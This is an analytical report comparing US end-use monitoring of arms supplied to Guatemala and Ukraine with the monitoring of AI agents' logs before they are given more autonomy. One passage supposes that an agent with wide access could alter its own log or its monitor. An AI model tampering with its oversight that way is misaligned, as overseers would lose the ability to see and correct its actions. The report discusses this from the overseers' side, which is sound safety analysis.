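# End-use monitoring of supplied arms compared with monitoring AI agents before they get more access

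## What the two kinds of monitoring are meant to catch

End-use monitoring is how an arms supplier checks, around or after delivery, whether the recipient keeps, secures and uses the arms as agreed. The United States, the world's largest supplier, has had a general legal duty to do this since 1996. Companies that build AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks, for example by running code or using websites, now do something comparable. They record and review an agent's actions, partly to decide how much more it may do. Arms suppliers and AI developers have both handed over something that can do harm, kept some way of seeing what happens next, and can expect requests for more.

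### Why a supplier keeps looking after delivery

A supplier can refuse to hand over weapons before delivery, but afterwards the recipient holds them. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA) is the Pentagon agency that runs much of the monitoring. According to *End Use Monitoring (EUM)*, a chapter in its manual, American officials are fully responsible for an item until title passes, when the recipient becomes responsible for it under the terms of the sale. Under those terms, the recipient promises to use the arms only for their intended purpose, to pass them to nobody outside its own government without written American consent, and to protect them about as well as the United States would. It also agrees to let American representatives observe the arms and to answer their questions, without which nobody could check the other promises.

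A government's signature on an arms agreement is weak evidence of how the arms will be used five years later. Thieves can empty a depot, and a commander who has never read the agreement can lend out trucks. The supplier therefore checks on the arms after delivery, and its findings are supposed to affect whether the same government gets more. *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal agencies for Congress, explains how this works in the United States. Under the Arms Export Control Act, the government may make no sales or deliveries to a partner that has used American arms in substantial violation of the agreed terms. A violation can be substantial because of the quantities involved or the gravity of the consequences. Either the President or Congress can determine that a substantial violation has occurred. The partner then stays ineligible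 until the President determines that the violation has stopped and accepts the partner's assurances that it will not recur.

More often, the record matters in a less drastic way, when embassy officials assess whether a partner can use a requested weapon as intended and safeguard its technology. GAO warned that without a reliable account of earlier investigations, officials may approve more arms for a partner that has already shown it cannot or will not comply. Staff at one embassy office told the auditors that they had never heard the outcome of the incidents they had reported, so they assumed the State Department had found no violation. Officials preparing the next sale may then overlook incidents that were never resolved.

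### "Reasonable assurance"

Congress added the monitoring duty to the Arms Export Control Act in July 1996 as section 40A, headed *End-use monitoring of defense articles and defense services* in the U.S. Code. The President must set up a programme that, "to the extent practicable", is "designed to provide reasonable assurance" that recipients comply with American requirements on use, transfers and security, and that they use the arms for the purposes the United States provided them for. The section covers arms delivered before 1996 as well as after, and arms that a recipient has since passed to a third party.

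This standard is modest. It applies to the programme's design, not its results, allows exceptions where checking is impracticable, and does not specify what share of items officials must inspect or what share of violations they must find. Congress was firmer about technology built into the arms, requiring that the President "shall ensure" that the programme prevents its diversion through reverse engineering or other means. Diversion is the movement of arms to a holder or use that the supplier did not authorise. The yearly report to Congress under section 40A of the U.S. Code's arms export chapter must describe the actions taken and account for money and staff, but it has to include the monitoring's findings only for small arms and light weapons, a requirement that Congress added in 2002.

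A separate part of the Act governs the reporting of three kinds of violation. A purpose violation is the use of arms for something the agreement does not allow. If the agreement does not specify permitted purposes, the Act supplies a list that includes internal security, legitimate self-defence and preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction. A transfer violation is handing arms to someone the United States has not approved, and a security violation is failing to keep them safe. The State Department must tell Congress of every unauthorised transfer that has taken place. According to GAO, the department has to report purpose and security violations only if they are substantial, but must do so as soon as it has information that one may have occurred.

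The three kinds of problem leave different traces. An inspector can discover a missing crate by counting and an inadequate lock by checking the storeroom door. Misuse is harder to detect, because a vehicle that soldiers drove to the wrong place one day can be back in the garage the next. In GAO's *Northern Triangle* (2022), an audit of equipment supplied to three Central American countries, Pentagon officials said they had designed their programme to verify custody and physical security, not how recipients use the equipment. That design is hard to reconcile with the 1996 amendment, which mentions use twice.

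### Golden Sentry and Blue Lantern

The President has divided end-use monitoring of arms between two departments. The Department of Defense (the Department of War in official documents of 2026) runs Golden Sentry, which covers government-to-government transfers. The State Department runs Blue Lantern for commercial sales, in which an American company exports arms to a foreign buyer under licence.

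Golden Sentry starts before anything ships, with written assurances on use, re-transfer and protection. DSCA's *Golden Sentry End Use Monitoring* lists these assurances among the program's key elements. After delivery, military staff at American embassies do most of the checking, at two levels.

Routine monitoring applies to everything supplied between governments unless officials have designated it for closer monitoring. Embassy staff must observe some item, or group of items, at least once a quarter, usually while visiting a base for another reason. DSCA tells them to look at every opportunity, but the quarterly minimum is the same however much American equipment the country holds. On one visit that GAO joined, officials watched helicopters undergoing maintenance and then filed a form noting no potential violation. In another country, an official noticed markings on American-supplied vehicles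 which suggested that the partner had moved them to a unit the United States had not authorised. Routine checks can therefore catch potential violations, but much depends on which items are observed and who observes them.

Enhanced monitoring is closer to an audit. It covers sensitive items such as advanced air-to-air missiles, Harpoon Block II missiles and certain night vision devices. Officials record every item's serial number at the start, then once a year count all the items again by serial number and assess the security of the places where they are stored. One official told GAO that he always examined the seals on missile containers and, if one was broken, checked the missile inside for tampering. A 2002 DSCA memorandum made transfers of these items conditional on "the principle of trust with verification".

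DSCA also sends its own teams, who grade both the recipient and the embassy staff on a scale from "Outstanding" to "Unsatisfactory". Under the DSCA manual, the agency circulates a schedule for the year, the embassy tells the recipient that a visit is coming, and about two weeks beforehand the embassy and recipient confirm which items the team will see at each site. Such a visit is a fair test of whether a recipient can show the team a missile and keep it behind a proper fence, but a poor test of what the recipient does with its trucks for the rest of the year. If intelligence or another source suggests a breach, DSCA's director can order a separate type of inspection.

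Enhanced checks take both governments time, so it matters which items receive them. The rules for choosing those items changed in 2026. An executive order of 6 February, published in the Federal Register as *Establishing an America First Arms Transfer Strategy* (2026), called for clear criteria within 90 days. DSCA's *Enhanced End Use Monitoring Criteria SAMM Chapter 8 Update* (2026) set them out in May. A military department that wants an item on the enhanced list now needs the signature of a general, an admiral or a civilian of similar rank. It must weigh the loss of critical military technology, the compromise of built-in encryption, and the danger that a portable, easily hidden weapon will reach saboteurs, insurgents or terrorists.

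The Stimson Center's *The America First Arms Transfer Strategy Reorders US Arms Transfer Priorities* interprets the order's directives in this area as mostly implying less of the regulation the order calls "onerous". But the order applies that word to the approval of re-transfers, and its stated aims for monitoring are better compliance and a lower risk of diversion. Still, requiring a general's signature to add an item seems more likely to shorten the list than to lengthen it. Outsiders cannot easily check whether the list has changed, because DSCA keeps it on a restricted site.

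For Blue Lantern, State Department officials review licence applications case by case against risk criteria and pick some for a check, either before they grant the licence, between licence and shipment, or after the goods have arrived. They use a watch list of about 295,000 names to help them choose. That figure comes from *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg of the department's report for fiscal year 2025, which also gives the share of cases closed that year that ended unfavourably as 27 percent. Much of the work is confirming that a buyer exists and is who it claims to be. Blue Lantern therefore partly screens the first transfer, while Golden Sentry mainly checks what happens afterwards.

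### From approving every action to reading the log

Suppose a software company gives an AI agent the job of fixing faults in its code. In the first week, an engineer has to approve every command the agent runs and every file it changes. This is slow, and after several hundred requests the engineer has refused almost none. The company then lets the agent edit and test code without asking, but still requires approval for anything that reaches customers. Two months later, the agent has a password to the internal servers and works through the night on a list of forty faults, and the engineer looks over the results in the morning. The company came to trust the agent through several small decisions rather than one large one, each based on how the previous stage had gone.

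Each of those decisions is an autonomy grant, which gives an agent more access, longer unsupervised running or fewer required approvals, and is the counterpart of the next arms sale. The evidence for granting it comes from the agent's trajectories. A trajectory is the full sequence of the agent's reasoning, actions and results in one task. It can include a chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. The log is the stored record of what the agent did, which people can review later.

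A monitor is a person or another AI model that reads an agent's trajectory and flags suspect behaviour. Developers give the job to a model mainly because an agent that runs all night produces far more text than an engineer can read. But a developer that doubts the agent has grounds to doubt a second model of the same kind. One answer is trusted monitoring, in which a person, or a model thought unlikely to help the agent misbehave, reviews the work of the more capable and less trusted system. However, the reviewer may not understand everything it reads.

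The monitor looks for violations similar to the three for arms. An agent may use its access for something outside its task, give a password or private data to someone with no right to it, or leave either where others can find it. But Golden Sentry's checks are strongest on custody, while the developer usually worries most about purpose, meaning what the agent does with access it legitimately holds.

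In arms transfers, the weapons are separate from the government that receives them, so an inspector who counts missiles gathers only indirect evidence about that government. With an AI agent, the thing supplied is access and the agent is the recipient. Its log therefore records the recipient's own conduct, which is evidence that arms inspectors don't get. But an agent with wide enough access might be able to alter the log or the monitor, while stored weapons can't interfere with their own inspection.

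### Five steps between misconduct and the next decision

A supplier can catch misconduct in time only if five things go right. We devised this five-part division for this report to compare arms inspections with AI logs.

1. The checks cover the item or activity. Some equipment that the Pentagon gave for counter-narcotics work required neither routine nor enhanced monitoring, as officials told GAO. An agent's run on a machine that keeps no log is in the same position.
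2. The check looks at the right thing. A count of serial numbers cannot show where soldiers drove a vehicle, and a monitor that reads only the agent's closing summary will miss a command that the summary leaves out.
3. Someone records the finding, in a form that others can retrieve.
4. Someone investigates. For American arms that is the State Department, which relies mainly on the Pentagon to bring it cases. In an AI company it might be a security team.
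5. The result reaches the people who decide on the next sale or autonomy grant before they decide.

The supplier fails to catch misconduct in time if any one of the five steps fails, so the chances of success at each step multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that each step succeeds 80% of the time when the one before it has succeeded. The supplier would then catch only about a third of the misconduct in time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A system can therefore seem to work well at every step and still miss most misconduct.

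Two of the terms in that product are coverage, the share of supplied items or agent activity that gets any check, and the detection rate, the share of actual misconduct within the covered part that the check flags. Coverage can overstate how much misconduct is within reach of the checks. Inspectors who see 80 percent of the depots have 80 percent of the misconduct within reach only if it is spread evenly, and a recipient with something to hide has every reason to keep it in the other 20 percent. The detection rate differs by type of violation. For example, a yearly count may find nearly every missing missile but almost no misuse.

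A check can work at every step and still catch a problem too late. If a thief empties a shelf of weapons the week after the annual count, most of a year may pass before anyone notices, and the weapons can be sold in the meantime. With an AI agent the delay is only hours, but by the time the engineer reads the log, the agent has already finished the night's forty tasks, along with anything else it did.

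## US-supplied Jeeps used for intimidation in Guatemala, 2018 to 2021

Between 2013 and 2018, the Pentagon gave Guatemala 220 Jeeps to fight the drug trade. They went to border task forces of police, soldiers and customs officers under the interior ministry. GAO gives the fullest account of the Jeeps' misuse in a 2022 audit, ordered by Congress, of how the Pentagon handles credible reports of misuse in El Salvador, Guatemala and Honduras.

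### Five allegations in three years

On 31 August 2018, seven of the Jeeps, with weapons mounted on them, circled the American embassy in Guatemala City. They later parked in front of the International Commission against Impunity in Guatemala (CICIG), a UN-backed body that investigated corruption. The commission had received more than a quarter of its budget from the United States and was reportedly looking into President Jimmy Morales's campaign finances. Photographs of the Jeeps were circulating by mid-morning, according to The Intercept's *U.S. Gave Military Jeeps to Guatemala to Fight Drug Trafficking* (2018). About two hours after the Jeeps first appeared outside the commission, Morales announced that he would not renew its mandate. The Pentagon later determined that the Jeeps were there to intimidate embassy officials.

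This came to light without an inspector. The same day, the embassy said publicly that the vehicles were American donations meant for the border regions. Guatemalan officials kept changing their explanation. One told the Americans in writing that the patrol had nothing to do with CICIG and that the Jeep crews had orders to protect "different justice and security entities". Ministers told the press it was a routine patrol against crime. In October, Morales said on the radio that he had sent the Jeeps in case of violent protests.

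The second allegation came from a photograph taken on 5 October 2018, which appeared to show one of the Jeeps patrolling the campus of the University of San Carlos, where student groups had protested against Morales. Several news outlets reported on it, and the Pentagon learned of it the next day. By then, Pentagon officials had discussed the August incident with Guatemala's defence minister at least twice. Two more allegations followed in January 2019, both that Jeeps were patrolling parts of the capital. The State Department asked Guatemala about them in a diplomatic note. GAO does not identify who saw the vehicles.

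The fifth allegation dates from 24 October 2021, when local media and social media accounts reported that a task force had used the Jeeps against people protesting about a mining company in El Estor. Guatemala assured the Pentagon that it had not sent the Jeeps. Pentagon officials tried to verify the photographs but could not determine where or when they were taken, and GAO mentions no record of the vehicles' movements to compare them with. The officials told GAO that they were still worried about the task force's conduct.

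The cases above are only those that American agencies reviewed. The Intercept obtained more than 100 pages of police and ministry documents, which the Guatemalan authorities had filed because a court ordered them to explain the August deployment. They show that on 23 April 2018 the police ordered eight Jeeps from two border task forces to the capital for a two-day crime operation, and moved more over the next four months. Guatemala did not tell the United States about any of these transfers. The press noticed the August intimidation within hours, four months after the diversion that made it possible had begun.

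### Outside the programme

The Pentagon had given the Jeeps under Section 1033 of the 1998 defence authorisation act, a counter-narcotics authority that did not require Golden Sentry monitoring. The transfer documents allowed American officials to monitor the Jeeps, but no rule required them to. Congress has since replaced Section 1033 with Section 333. State Department officials told GAO that equipment given to these three countries under Section 333 is subject to Golden Sentry under the terms of the agreements. The change does not cover the 220 Jeeps, which were given under the earlier authority.

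The State Department, which normally investigates allegations of misuse, decided that the Jeeps were not its responsibility because they were outside Golden Sentry. The Pentagon said that its role was to report allegations to the State Department, not to investigate them. Neither opened an official investigation into any of the five allegations, although Breaking Belize News (2018) quoted a Pentagon spokesman as saying, "We are investigating the apparent misuse". This left nobody responsible for establishing what had happened in each case. The Pentagon did question Guatemalan officials, and its policy review concluded that Guatemala had repeatedly misused the Jeeps.

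Neither department formally notified Congress either, again because the Jeeps were outside the programme. But the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2018) complained about the misuse in a letter in early September. Three members of the House went to Guatemala later that month to investigate, according to the human rights group PBI-USA. The group's own staff also heard embassy officials describe the patrols as intimidation.

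Record-keeping was worse. Each department keeps a spreadsheet of alleged violations, and at first both listed only the August 2018 incident. Officials initially told GAO that they had reviewed two allegations, but the auditors found three more in the departments' own documents. The staff who maintained the Pentagon's spreadsheet had not heard about El Estor and added it only after GAO asked. Anyone checking either spreadsheet before approving more equipment would have found one incident instead of a pattern of complaints about the same kind of vehicle and, in several cases, the same unit.

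Pentagon officials told GAO that they would have responded no differently if the Jeeps had been in Golden Sentry. Visits might not have helped either. Embassy staff checked Jeeps in Guatemala during fiscal year 2021, including at the unit involved in the earlier allegations, and the El Estor allegation arose less than a month after that fiscal year ended.

### Custody and security, not use

After the August incident, a member of Congress asked whether foreign governments might be misusing other, less obvious equipment. The Pentagon answered that it relied on Golden Sentry to investigate reports of violations, hold governments accountable and help prevent repeats. But Pentagon officials told GAO that the programme checks the custody and security of equipment, not how it is used.

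The Pentagon defended this position in a letter responding to the audit. It explained that its staff do not watch the recipient's operations, so they are "unlikely to observe any misuse", and reports are more likely to come from third parties. The department also relies on the recipient's assurances and on the recipient's interest in getting more American equipment. According to the letter, real concerns are rare and much more likely to come from a misunderstanding about the need for American approval than from bad faith.

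The first part is reasonable, because a handful of embassy staff cannot follow every donated truck and the law requires only what is practicable. The claim about bad faith is weaker, because officials who do not monitor how equipment is used have little basis for estimating how often recipients deliberately misuse it. Guatemala is also a poor example of a misunderstanding, since the allegations continued after American officials had raised the matter with a minister.

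Relying on third parties works only if someone reads their reports and follows them up. In 2018, the Miami Herald reported that Honduran military police had used American-made rifles to injure and kill civilians. Neither the State Department nor the Pentagon investigated. State Department officials were unsure whether the rifles came from a commercial sale or a Pentagon programme, and the Pentagon, which had supplied similar rifles, did not answer GAO's questions about whether it had checked. The State Department's own human rights report for 2021 described credible reports of unlawful killings by El Salvador's security forces, but department officials said they had not considered using such reports to look for misused equipment. Third parties also notice some equipment much more readily than others, since an armed Jeep outside an embassy attracts cameras and a radio or a pair of night vision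 goggles probably does not.

### Errors in the lists

Golden Sentry also had trouble with custody, which its officials said was its purpose. GAO found that the embassy offices in all three countries had the wrong list of items for enhanced monitoring.

The Pentagon gave GAO a spreadsheet of 303 items in El Salvador that required enhanced checks. A second spreadsheet showed that staff had completed those checks on 35 items between October 2016 and September 2021. Staff had wrongly believed that the other 268 did not need them. An office that makes this mistake can appear fully compliant because it has inspected everything on its own list, even though it has checked only 12 percent of the items it should have.

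Honduras had 70 night vision devices that needed enhanced checks. One spreadsheet contained no information about any checks, while another recorded that staff had completed every check due between April and September 2021. Officials told the auditors that the second was probably wrong, because staff had mistakenly decided that the devices did not require enhanced monitoring. If so, the second spreadsheet showed full compliance because of a data error, and nobody had done the inspections. In Guatemala, staff made the opposite mistake and spent time on night vision devices that belonged to the State Department's Blue Lantern programme. Senior officials measured all three offices against these lists for years before anyone checked whether the lists were accurate.

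Routine monitoring was less demanding. In one 2019 check, staff looked at ten boats, two trailers and eight vehicles, but they completed another by viewing a social media post of a donated aeroplane being loaded with COVID-19 vaccines, and another by watching five helicopters fly during an Independence Day celebration. These last two checks confirmed that the aircraft existed and could be used, and the post also showed one good use. But watching a celebration is a poor way to detect misuse, because a recipient is least likely to misuse equipment in public.

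Even so, offices often missed the quarterly minimum. From fiscal year 2017 to 2021, El Salvador's office recorded a check in every quarter in four of the five years. The offices in Guatemala and Honduras did so in only one year each, and the Honduras office recorded no routine checks in another year.

### Thirty-eight more Jeeps

On the day of the embassy incident, another 38 Jeeps, worth almost $3 million, were clearing customs at a Guatemalan port. On 9 October 2018, House Democrats Engel and Moulton (2018) asked in *Letter to Mike Pompeo, Secretary of State* for a hold on all military equipment for Guatemala until the State Department had investigated. Two days later, the Pentagon, which had already received the first two allegations, signed an agreement to give the 38 Jeeps to another border task force.

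On 12 February 2019, about five and a half months after the first incident, the Pentagon halted that transfer, along with all new equipment and training for the task forces. The Associated Press (2019) reported that the embassy publicly confirmed the decision in March and said it would judge future support for the defence ministry case by case.

The task forces kept the equipment they already had. Pentagon officials said they had no authority to take back the misused Jeeps, and they added no monitoring or conditions for the other equipment they had given the task forces. In June 2022, the unit responsible for the misuse still had American cargo trucks, radios, protective vests and night vision devices. The Pentagon had asked Guatemala in May 2022 to move the task forces' Jeeps to the army. Guatemala agreed but had not done so by mid-July.

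The 38 new Jeeps stayed in storage in Guatemala. In September 2021, the Pentagon told Congress that it intended to give them to the army instead, but it dropped the plan after a member of the House Appropriations Committee objected. The El Estor allegation came a month later. In September 2022, nearly four years after the agreement, the Pentagon still had not decided what to do with the Jeeps.

In October 2022, the United States gave the army 95 other vehicles, a mix of trucks, cars and motorcycles worth $4.4 million, also for border security. Adam Isacson of the Washington Office on Latin America, an advocacy group, objected to the gift, partly because of the Jeeps. His article *The U.S. Announced a New Military Aid Donation to Guatemala* treats the misuse at El Estor as established, which the Pentagon never did. But he also acknowledges that American support for the border task forces never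 recovered. The misuse had much greater consequences for those units than for the government that controlled them, which weakens the Pentagon's argument that recipients behave well to protect future supplies. The new vehicles, at least, were supplied under Section 333, so Golden Sentry covered them.

### The Pentagon's objections and later changes

GAO made five recommendations, and the Pentagon rejected two, saying its manual already covered them. One was about recording allegations, and the Pentagon quoted the rules for how embassy staff report a suspected violation. GAO replied that these rules did not specify what DSCA should enter in its own records. The other was about the faulty lists, and the Pentagon noted that the manual already makes embassy offices responsible for keeping them accurate. GAO replied that all three offices had failed to do so and that someone else should check.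 GAO has since tracked the government's progress on all five recommendations.

| Recommendation | Response in 2022 | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Set rules for how DSCA records and tracks alleged misuse | Pentagon disagreed | Open, January 2026 |
| Set rules for investigating misuse of equipment outside Golden Sentry | Pentagon agreed | Implemented, June 2026 |
| Name who verifies the lists for enhanced monitoring | Pentagon disagreed | Implemented, June 2026 |
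| Evaluate whether Golden Sentry gives reasonable assurance about use | Pentagon agreed | Open, December 2025 |
| Set rules for recording misuse in the State Department's tracker | State Department agreed | Open, May 2025 |

The two completed changes address real failures. Regional military commands must now check the accuracy of the monitoring data at least quarterly. If there is another allegation about equipment like the Jeeps, the Pentagon must work with the State Department to identify who should investigate. That should prevent a repeat of 2018, when each department left the job to the other, although they will still have to decide who is responsible each time an allegation arrives.

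Progress on use has been much slower. In September 2024, Pentagon officials said they were working with the State Department on a study of Golden Sentry, and in December 2025 they told GAO much the same. GAO classes this recommendation as a priority, a label it reserves for changes that could significantly improve how government works. But the Pentagon had 53 open priority recommendations by July 2026, and arms monitoring was not among the three areas that GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) highlighted for the Secretary.

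## Counting sensitive weapons in Ukraine during the war

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made it difficult for Golden Sentry even to count weapons. Counting should be what the program does best, since it checks custody rather than use, as the Guatemalan Jeeps showed. But American inspectors were leaving Ukraine just as the United States and its allies sent it thousands of weapons that require enhanced monitoring, including Javelin anti-tank missiles, Stinger anti-aircraft missiles and Switchblade attack drones.

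The counts of these weapons covered roughly 4 percent of the aid by value. The weapons were worth about $1.7 billion by June 2023, and GAO's *Ukraine* (2024), an audit of deliveries and monitoring, puts the security assistance authorised by that September at about $42 billion. Some of the remaining aid paid for training and services, but it also included tanks, artillery and ammunition, which received only routine monitoring.

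### From serial number to database

In peacetime, the branch of the American military that supplies the weapons sends their serial numbers to a help desk at DSCA, which enters them in a central database. Once the weapons arrive, staff from the defence office at the American embassy have 90 days to find each one and match its number to the record. Yearly counts follow. The recipient must report any weapon it fires, loses or destroys, and officials then mark that weapon as inactive so that nobody keeps looking for it.

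The DoD Office of Inspector General's January 2024 report, *Evaluation of the DoD’s Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles*, shows how each of these steps failed.

The first count failed for lack of staff. The State Department ordered most American staff out of the Kyiv embassy on 12 February 2022, and six days later the military's European Command suspended enhanced checks. In July, the defence office sent more staff to the logistics hubs in Poland to count weapons before they crossed the border. But the hubs were some distance apart, and in March 2023 the office had one American employee on site, helped by three local staff. The American soldiers handling the cargo did not fully know which items needed to be counted. The office had to recall some weapons from Ukraine to count them, and others went in uncounted.

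The serial numbers often arrived late too. DSCA frequently learned of a weapon only when someone in Poland or Ukraine scanned its barcode, so it was building its list from the same scans that were supposed to check it. The Air Force office responsible for advanced air-to-air missiles sent no numbers at all, because it did not know it had to. In March 2022, the Army emailed DSCA the serial numbers of a batch of Stinger gripstocks, the reusable units that fire the missiles. DSCA overlooked the email for 14 months, until the watchdog asked for the records. In February 2023, more than half of the gripstocks sent to Ukraine were missing from the database.

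The annual count was harder still because weapons often reached the front within days of entering Ukraine, and officials knew of no safe way to count them there. Ukraine's forces had ten barcode scanners, all at logistics sites behind the lines. American staff hoped to make about two counting trips a month inside the country.

The evaluators used two samples to measure how many weapons had been counted. The first contained 129 Stinger gripstocks and Javelin launch units recorded before October 2022. Both are reusable, so they should still have existed unless lost or destroyed. By late March 2023, nobody had counted any of the 68 gripstocks, and American staff had counted only 8 of the 61 launch units. The second sample contained 174 weapons of all types recorded between October 2022 and early February 2023, after the scanners arrived. American staff had counted 36 percent of these and Ukrainian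 forces another 42 percent, leaving 22 percent uncounted.

Even completed counts could be slow to reach the database. Embassy staff could update only one record at a time and depended on DSCA's help desk for anything larger. In February 2023, thousands of Ukrainian counts had not yet been uploaded. The software also set the wrong date for the next count for 73 of the 174 sampled weapons. Eight air-to-air missiles had the same last inventory date, but the software scheduled the next count for three of them three months later than for the other five. GAO had reported a similar fault in a 2019 audit of equipment sent to Lebanon.

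### What "delinquent" means

According to the DoD Office of Inspector General, inventories were delinquent on 2 June 2023 for $1.005 billion of the $1.699 billion of designated weapons, or 59 percent by value. The database marks a weapon as delinquent if nobody has recorded a first count within 90 days of its entry, or another count within a year of the last one, so a delinquent weapon is not necessarily missing.

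A missile listed as delinquent, meaning overdue for a count, might be in a Ukrainian depot that nobody has visited, or it might have been fired or stolen. Its database entry would look the same in all three cases. For more than a year, Ukraine reported how many missiles it had fired but not their serial numbers, so officials could not tell which records to close. One official told the evaluators that the database still listed thousands of used weapons as active and overdue for a count.

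The figure could also be too low because the 90 days run from a weapon's entry in the database, not its arrival in Ukraine. A weapon that nobody had entered could not be delinquent, and if a weapon was entered a year after it arrived, its count was not overdue for another 90 days.

The evaluators said that high delinquency may increase the risk of theft or diversion, but they did not try to establish whether anyone had diverted weapons, which they said was beyond their scope. The Pentagon's criminal investigators handle such allegations separately. The Pentagon's policy office objected to the emphasis, arguing that perfectly accurate, real-time inventories were not feasible in a war and that the United States could still reasonably conclude that Ukraine was meeting its obligations on use, transfer and security.

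The war explains why nobody counted weapons at the front, but it is a poor excuse for the unread email or the faulty software. The records were also unreliable before the invasion. In a 2020 evaluation, the same watchdog found inaccurate data on night vision devices in Ukraine, late reports of losses, and serial-number stickers that fell off in the field. It recommended that DSCA withhold support for more of the devices until Ukraine reported losses on time. During the war, the United States kept delivering designated weapons while more than half of the counts were overdue.

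### Letting Ukraine count its own weapons

In February 2022, when American staff left, European Command told Ukrainian officials to inspect and document the weapons themselves. DSCA added this to its manual on 20 December 2022. Where conditions are too dangerous for American staff, the recipient's forces may now do the first and annual counts and report the results. Under a separate agreement with the embassy, Ukraine promised to count most designated weapons every quarter and night vision devices twice a year, and to report losses within four days.

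The embassy's defence office accepted this mainly because it had no workable alternative. Its chief wrote in November 2023 that Ukraine held more than 50,000 designated items, most of them with front-line units in places his staff could not travel to. He added that his staff could not have counted that many even with unrestricted access.

From May 2023, Ukraine's reports gave each weapon's serial number, when and where Ukraine had accepted it, and the receipt number for its transfer to a unit. For weapons lost or used, they also gave the reference numbers of the battlefield report and any internal investigation. An inspector can therefore ask for specific documents instead of relying on Ukraine's word alone. By the last quarter of 2023, Ukraine was providing updates on more than 43 percent of the designated items it had received.

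The best evidence of Ukraine's good faith is that it reported weapons the Americans did not know it had. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (December 2024) describes serial numbers that were on Ukraine's lists but not in DSCA's database, including some for night vision devices that the United States had sent from its own stocks. A government that wanted to sell weapons secretly would have little reason to declare the ones its supplier had no record of.

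The lists could be inaccurate even when Ukraine reported in good faith. Ukraine reported 421 items as lost, destroyed or used and later listed them as on hand. These corrections are somewhat reassuring, since someone covering up a theft would not put the weapon back on the list. But they also show that a report of a weapon's destruction could be wrong. A later count can reveal the error if the weapon is still on hand, but not if it was stolen.

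Whether a Ukrainian report could be proved false depends on the weapon. If Ukraine lists a launcher as on hand, an American can ask to see it, at least when it is somewhere safe. A fired missile leaves nothing to inspect, so if an officer sells a missile and reports it as fired, the record looks the same as if he had fired it. Only a witness, an investigation or the missile's reappearance somewhere else would expose him.

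American officials did not make full use of the evidence they had. Ukraine's loss reports were one of the few sources that might have revealed a suspicious pattern. However, the five that DSCA gave the evaluators for the winter of 2022–23 had arrived an average of 246 days after the loss. Another evaluation by the watchdog, in June 2024, found that European Command did not consistently review the reports it received. It recommended changing the agreement with Ukraine so that loss reports had to include weapons that might have been captured or misused.

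GAO found in March 2024 that the Pentagon had never formally assessed whether its modified monitoring worked. The Pentagon agreed to do so, but GAO still lists the recommendation as open. GAO's last recorded progress is from April 2025, when the Pentagon promised to take steps and send more information by July. That April, DSCA also changed its handbook to require officials to enter every reported potential violation in its central record, even though the Pentagon had rejected GAO's recommendation to do this.

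### How delinquency fell to 12 percent

The DoD Office of Inspector General found a large improvement in the year after its first evaluation.

| | 2 June 2023 | 31 May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of designated weapons sent to Ukraine | $1.69 billion | $2.61 billion |
| Value of weapons with delinquent inventories | $1 billion | $200 million |
| Share of weapons with delinquent inventories | 60 percent | 12 percent |

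Part of this came from better work on the American side. The evaluators sampled 141 weapons that the United States had supplied directly and found that DSCA had entered 137 of them in the database within 45 days of transfer. In April 2024, the evaluators visited the hub in Poland and confirmed that the soldiers handling the cargo were now trained on which weapons had to be counted.

The rest of the improvement is harder to judge. When Ukraine reported weapons as used, lost or destroyed, officials marked them as inactive and removed them from the delinquent list. This is correct, since those weapons can no longer be counted, but it means that delinquency can fall without anyone inspecting a weapon. The Pentagon withheld the numbers of items from the published report, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the fall came from weapons being counted and how much from weapons being reported gone.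 Ukraine's reports were also often delayed. Of the weapons reported gone in its inventory for the first quarter of 2024, 49 percent had been used, lost or destroyed before November 2023.

Two-thirds of the weapons still overdue for inventory in April 2024 had entered Ukraine in 2022, and nobody had ever counted 91 percent of those. The evaluators concluded that Ukraine had probably fired many of them, and the embassy's defence office agreed. This is plausible because over half of the uncounted weapons were expendable items such as missiles. However, the evaluators based their conclusion partly on the weapons being missing from Ukraine's later inventories, and a diverted missile would be missing from those inventories too.

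Monitoring of weapons donated by other countries still had a serious gap. The State Department must approve these transfers, but it had no agreement with the Pentagon to notify the embassy offices in the donor country and Ukraine. The evaluators sampled 175 donated weapons and found no inventory data for 52 of them. Only one of the 50 Stinger missiles in the sample had a recorded first count. GAO reported in August 2024 that Pentagon officials often learned of an approved donation only when the weapons reached Ukraine, if at all.

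In September 2023, DSCA added a group of donated Stinger missiles and gripstocks to Ukraine's list, and by May 2024, 99 percent of them had no inventory information. Officials at the American embassy office in the donor country believed that the weapons had never been sent, though someone looking only at the database might have suspected a major theft.

### Undetected diversion, or little diversion to detect?

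Because of these gaps, someone could have diverted weapons unnoticed. For much of 2022 and 2023, gripstocks could have disappeared between the border and the front without any change in the database, because it did not list many of them. Coverage was especially poor for Stinger equipment, which one person can carry and use to bring down an aircraft. A low overall delinquency rate would do little to reassure a supplier worried about a few weapons reaching terrorists.

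Ukraine had strong reasons to keep its weapons, because units under attack needed the missiles and the government needed the next shipment. In November 2023, both the defence office in Kyiv and European Command wrote that there was "no evidence of unauthorized or illicit transfer" of designated weapons. Defense One (2024) reported that the watchdog had found no systematic diversion of key weapons, although the tracking problems had given politicians such as JD Vance, then a senator, material for their arguments over aid.

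The statements from Kyiv and European Command are weak evidence by themselves, because their staff could not visit most of the weapons and did not consistently examine the loss reports. Ukraine's incentives are better evidence, at least against large-scale or government-organised diversion. A large trade in Stingers would also have been hard to hide from others, including the Pentagon's criminal investigators. But a storekeeper far from the front may care more about money than about the next shipment, and the loss of a few dozen items could easily go unnoticed.

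The inventories can show that a particular launcher was in Ukrainian hands on the day an American saw it, but not how many weapons went missing. Staff could learn more by choosing launchers at random from Ukraine's list and asking to see them at short notice, wherever it was safe to travel. No count can now show whether the missiles Ukraine says it fired were actually fired or stolen. Several embassy officials told the DoD Office of Inspector General that they might not be able to account fully for some weapons until after the war, when Ukraine's need to keep every missile will be less urgent.

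## Tracing diverted weapons recovered from Islamic State and in Sudan

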